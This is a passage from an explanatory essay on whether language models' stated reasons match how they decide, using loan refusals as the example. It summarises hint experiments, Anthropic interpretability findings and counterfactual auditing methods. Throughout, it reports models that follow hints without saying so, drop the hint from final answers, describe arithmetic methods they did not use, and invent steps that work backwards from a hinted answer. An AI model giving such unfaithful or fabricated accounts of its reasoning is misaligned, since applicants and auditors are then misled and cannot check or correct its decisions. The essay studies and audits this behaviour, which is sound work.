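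Young repeated the experiment on 12 models whose parameters anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint, all of which pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged that they acknowledged relying on the hint in their reasoning in 70% of these cases. The rate ranged from 40% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models were not clearly more likely to acknowledge it.

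DeepSeek R1 reached 75% in this experiment, nearly twice its earlier rate of 39%. To explain the difference, Young suggests that his hints were blunter, that the company may have updated the model, and that his judge applied a looser standard. Neither rate is a fixed property of the model, so a lender should not advertise such a figure.

The share of reasoning that counts as acknowledging a hint depends heavily on the standard used. By Young's main measure, 54% of the reasoning acknowledged a hint about a professor's opinion. By a second measure, which searched for telltale phrases and then asked three other models about any reasoning that contained none, the figure was 97%. A search for the word "professor" would count reasoning such as "The professor says C, but I'll work it out myself" as an acknowledgement, even if the model then chose C only because the professor had.

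Models acknowledged 79% of the hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 36% of those presented as their own earlier answers. This is worrying for ordinary decisions, because a model that assesses loans will rarely see a stolen answer key but may often see an earlier assessment or a colleague's opinion in the file. Young also cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek R1 acknowledged 95% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

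These experiments have several weaknesses. A model that is unsure of an answer may change it after any small change in wording. If it happens to switch to the hinted option, Young counts the hint as an influence, and counts the reasoning as unfaithful if it doesn't mention the hint. The experiments also added artificial hints to four-option exam questions, whereas a lender's files contain dozens of real facts that might influence a model.

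Zaman and Srivastava raise a more basic objection in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), which used three small language models. They argue that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, the professor's opinion might lead a model to write down three points in favour of C, which might then lead it to answer C. The points would have contributed to the answer, although the record would be incomplete.

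That is a fair criticism of anyone who calls such reasoning fake, but it is less help to a refused applicant. If her foreign surname led the model to rate her work history lower, as it might lead an employer to, a letter citing her work history would give a real step in the decision but omit the effect of her surname, which is the part she could challenge in court.

An applicant is also unlikely to see the reasoning, since a lender would normally send her only the final answer. Young searched both for keywords acknowledging the hint and found them in about 88% of the reasoning but only 29% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young describes this as suppression, but a final answer to an exam question may be too short to mention much. The gap still gives lenders a reason to keep the reasoning and have someone check their letters to applicants against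 it.

### How a model added 36 and 59

Hint experiments compare a model's inputs with its outputs. Researchers can also look inside a model and try to identify patterns of activity that correspond to particular concepts and trace how one pattern affects another. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes such work on Claude 3.5 Haiku. To check that a pattern affected the model's answer, the researchers altered it. In one test, the model was about to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When they replaced the pattern for Texas with the one for California, its answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

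Anthropic's researchers used the same approach to find out how the model adds 36 and 59. One set of patterns estimated the size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, and together they produced 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to find its own way of doing arithmetic.

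Other models don't seem to follow the schoolbook method either. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* describes three mid-sized models that represent numbers as points on a kind of spiral, and proposes that the models add two numbers by combining their positions on the spiral.

The schoolbook account justifies 95, because anyone who follows the steps will see that the answer is right. But it is a bad explanation of how the model reached that answer, and somebody who used it to predict which sums the model would get wrong would look for mistakes in carrying. Similarly, a model asked why it recommended refusing a loan could give a textbook account of sound lending that supports the decision but had little to do with how the model reached it.

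Models sometimes describe their methods correctly. When Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, it wrote that it was taking the square root of 64, and the researchers found patterns that corresponded to that step. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of it. If they also gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and filled in steps that would lead to that answer.

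"No trace" is weaker than it sounds, because Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of what the model computes, even for short prompts, and that some of what it shows may come from the tools rather than the model. At the time, people needed a few hours to understand the results for a prompt of a few dozen words. A lender could not have examined 4,000 refusals this way, though an auditor might have examined a single disputed one.

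### Whether models can report their own processing

If a model only imitates human explanations when it explains itself, its account will still be right when the model happens to work as people do. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people, too, explain themselves much as an onlooker would. To show that a model has better access to its own workings than an onlooker has, researchers need to ask it about something that nobody could guess.

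In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Dillon Plunkett and colleagues tested whether models can accurately report how they make choices. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to choose between things such as flats, holidays and loans. The researchers set the weight of each feature at random, so a model might learn to give a lot of weight to natural light in a flat and hardly any to noise. The models could not have guessed these weights from common sense, but they reported them with some accuracy. Further training on correct reports made them more accurate, including about kinds of decision that this training had not covered.

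This is good evidence that a language model can sometimes report what drives its choices. But the researchers had just put those weights into the model, and each choice depended on only a few of them. Nobody knows the corresponding weights for an ordinary model that assesses loans, so nobody can check its reports in the same way.

For *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), Belinda Li and colleagues measured aspects of models' internal computations, such as how much particular words in a prompt affected an output, then trained models to describe the results. Models were generally better at describing their own computations than those of other models, which suggests that they were using some information that an outsider lacked. The researchers treated their measurements as the correct answers, so the models' reports can only be as good as those measurements, which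 capture only part of what happens inside a model.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied which parts of a model's processing the model can put into words. For every word in the vocabulary of each of Anthropic's own models they studied, they measured how a small change in the model's internal state would affect its tendency to produce that word, immediately or later, and averaged the result over 1,000 texts. This gave them a pattern for each word, which they used to list the words a model was ready to use in the middle of a task, whether or not it went on to use them.

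Some of the steps a model could name do lead to its answers. In one test, the model had to complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The pattern for "spider" was active inside the model, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped that pattern for the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

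But the patterns for words made up no more than a tenth of the variation in the models' internal states, and some tasks didn't depend on them. The researchers showed Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then said the language was "French" and, when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, answered "Victor Hugo" instead of "García Márquez". But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. They got much the same results with eight passages.

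The model used the language of the passage in every task, but its report of the language depended on one pattern and its continuation of the passage depended on something else. If a loan model responds to surnames the way this model continued the passage, asking it about surnames may not reveal their effect, even if nothing in its training encouraged it to hide anything. In *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic compares the part a model can report to the thoughts that people can describe, as opposed to the brain activity that keeps them breathing.

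Another experiment shows how easily a model can misreport where a thought came from. Gurnee and colleagues told a model that somebody might have planted a thought in it, and they wrote the start of its reply, which claimed that it had detected one. When they had planted the pattern for "lightning", the model usually named lightning. When they had planted nothing, its most likely answer was "elephant". The pattern for "elephant" was already active while the model processed the question, so the answer named something that was really there, but the claim that somebody had planted it was false.

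The method finds only concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary, usually a short word or part of one, so it could miss "gap in employment". Gurnee and colleagues call the method approximate and incomplete, and 30% of the swaps failed even in the larger models. It provides better evidence that a model used a concept than that it didn't.

Gurnee and colleagues also found a way to make stated reasons affect behaviour. They trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect, but never rewarded it for acting on them. The model still behaved better in the same situations when nobody interrupted it, and most of the improvement disappeared when the researchers removed the patterns for words such as "honest". So training a language model to give reasons can apparently lead it to act on them, as Peters says people come to act on the reasons they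 give.

### Changing the factor that the reason names

The most direct way to test a stated reason is to change the factor it names, keep everything else the same, and see whether the output changes as the reason implies. The experimenters who swapped "spider" for "ant" did this inside a model, but an auditor can do it by changing the input, without knowing anything about the model's internal patterns.

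Suppose a lender's language model has recommended refusing 200 applicants, each time giving the reason that the applicant had not been in their job long enough. An auditor first reruns all 200 files unchanged, because language models don't always give the same answer twice, and the model approves 10. Next she changes the time in the job to six years in every file, and the model approves 120, so the stated reason did matter in many of these cases. Finally she restores the original times and changes only the postcodes. If the model approves 70, the postcode also mattered, although the model never mentioned it.

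A researcher who plants a hint is running the last part of this test. That part can catch only the omissions somebody thinks to look for. If the auditor had tried the postcode but not the surname, she could have wrongly declared the reasons complete.

A factor can also affect the score without changing the decision. If the woman who scored 12 had 10 years instead of 6, she would have 20 points, and the lender would still refuse her. The auditor should therefore look at the score if there is one, and change two factors together if either alone might be enough for a refusal. If a letter calls something the main reason, changing it should usually make more difference than a comparable change to anything else.

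The altered files have to describe people who could exist. If the auditor gives a 20-year-old fifteen years in the same job, she will learn little about how the model treats real applicants. If she changes an applicant's sex but keeps the first name, the model may still respond to the name.

An auditor can also test written reasoning by altering it. Young describes experiments from 2023 in which Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short or inserted mistakes, then checked whether its answer changed. How much the answer depended on the reasoning varied a good deal from task to task. If an auditor deletes everything a model wrote about employment and the model still recommends the refusal, that passage was probably not needed for the decision, although the model could have reached the same result a different way the second time.

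Lenders can avoid part of the problem by having a language model write the calculation as a short program, which an ordinary computer then runs. If the program multiplies income by years and compares the result with 25, that is certainly how the score was produced. Young points out that this doesn't work for questions that nobody can express as code. The program also doesn't explain why the language model wrote it to multiply those two factors, which an applicant with a low income might well want to know.

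A loan applicant can't run most tests of whether the lender's stated reasons are the real ones, because she would have to send the lender dozens of applications with false details. A regulator or an independent auditor has to run the tests instead, and the lender has to hand over the model and the files.
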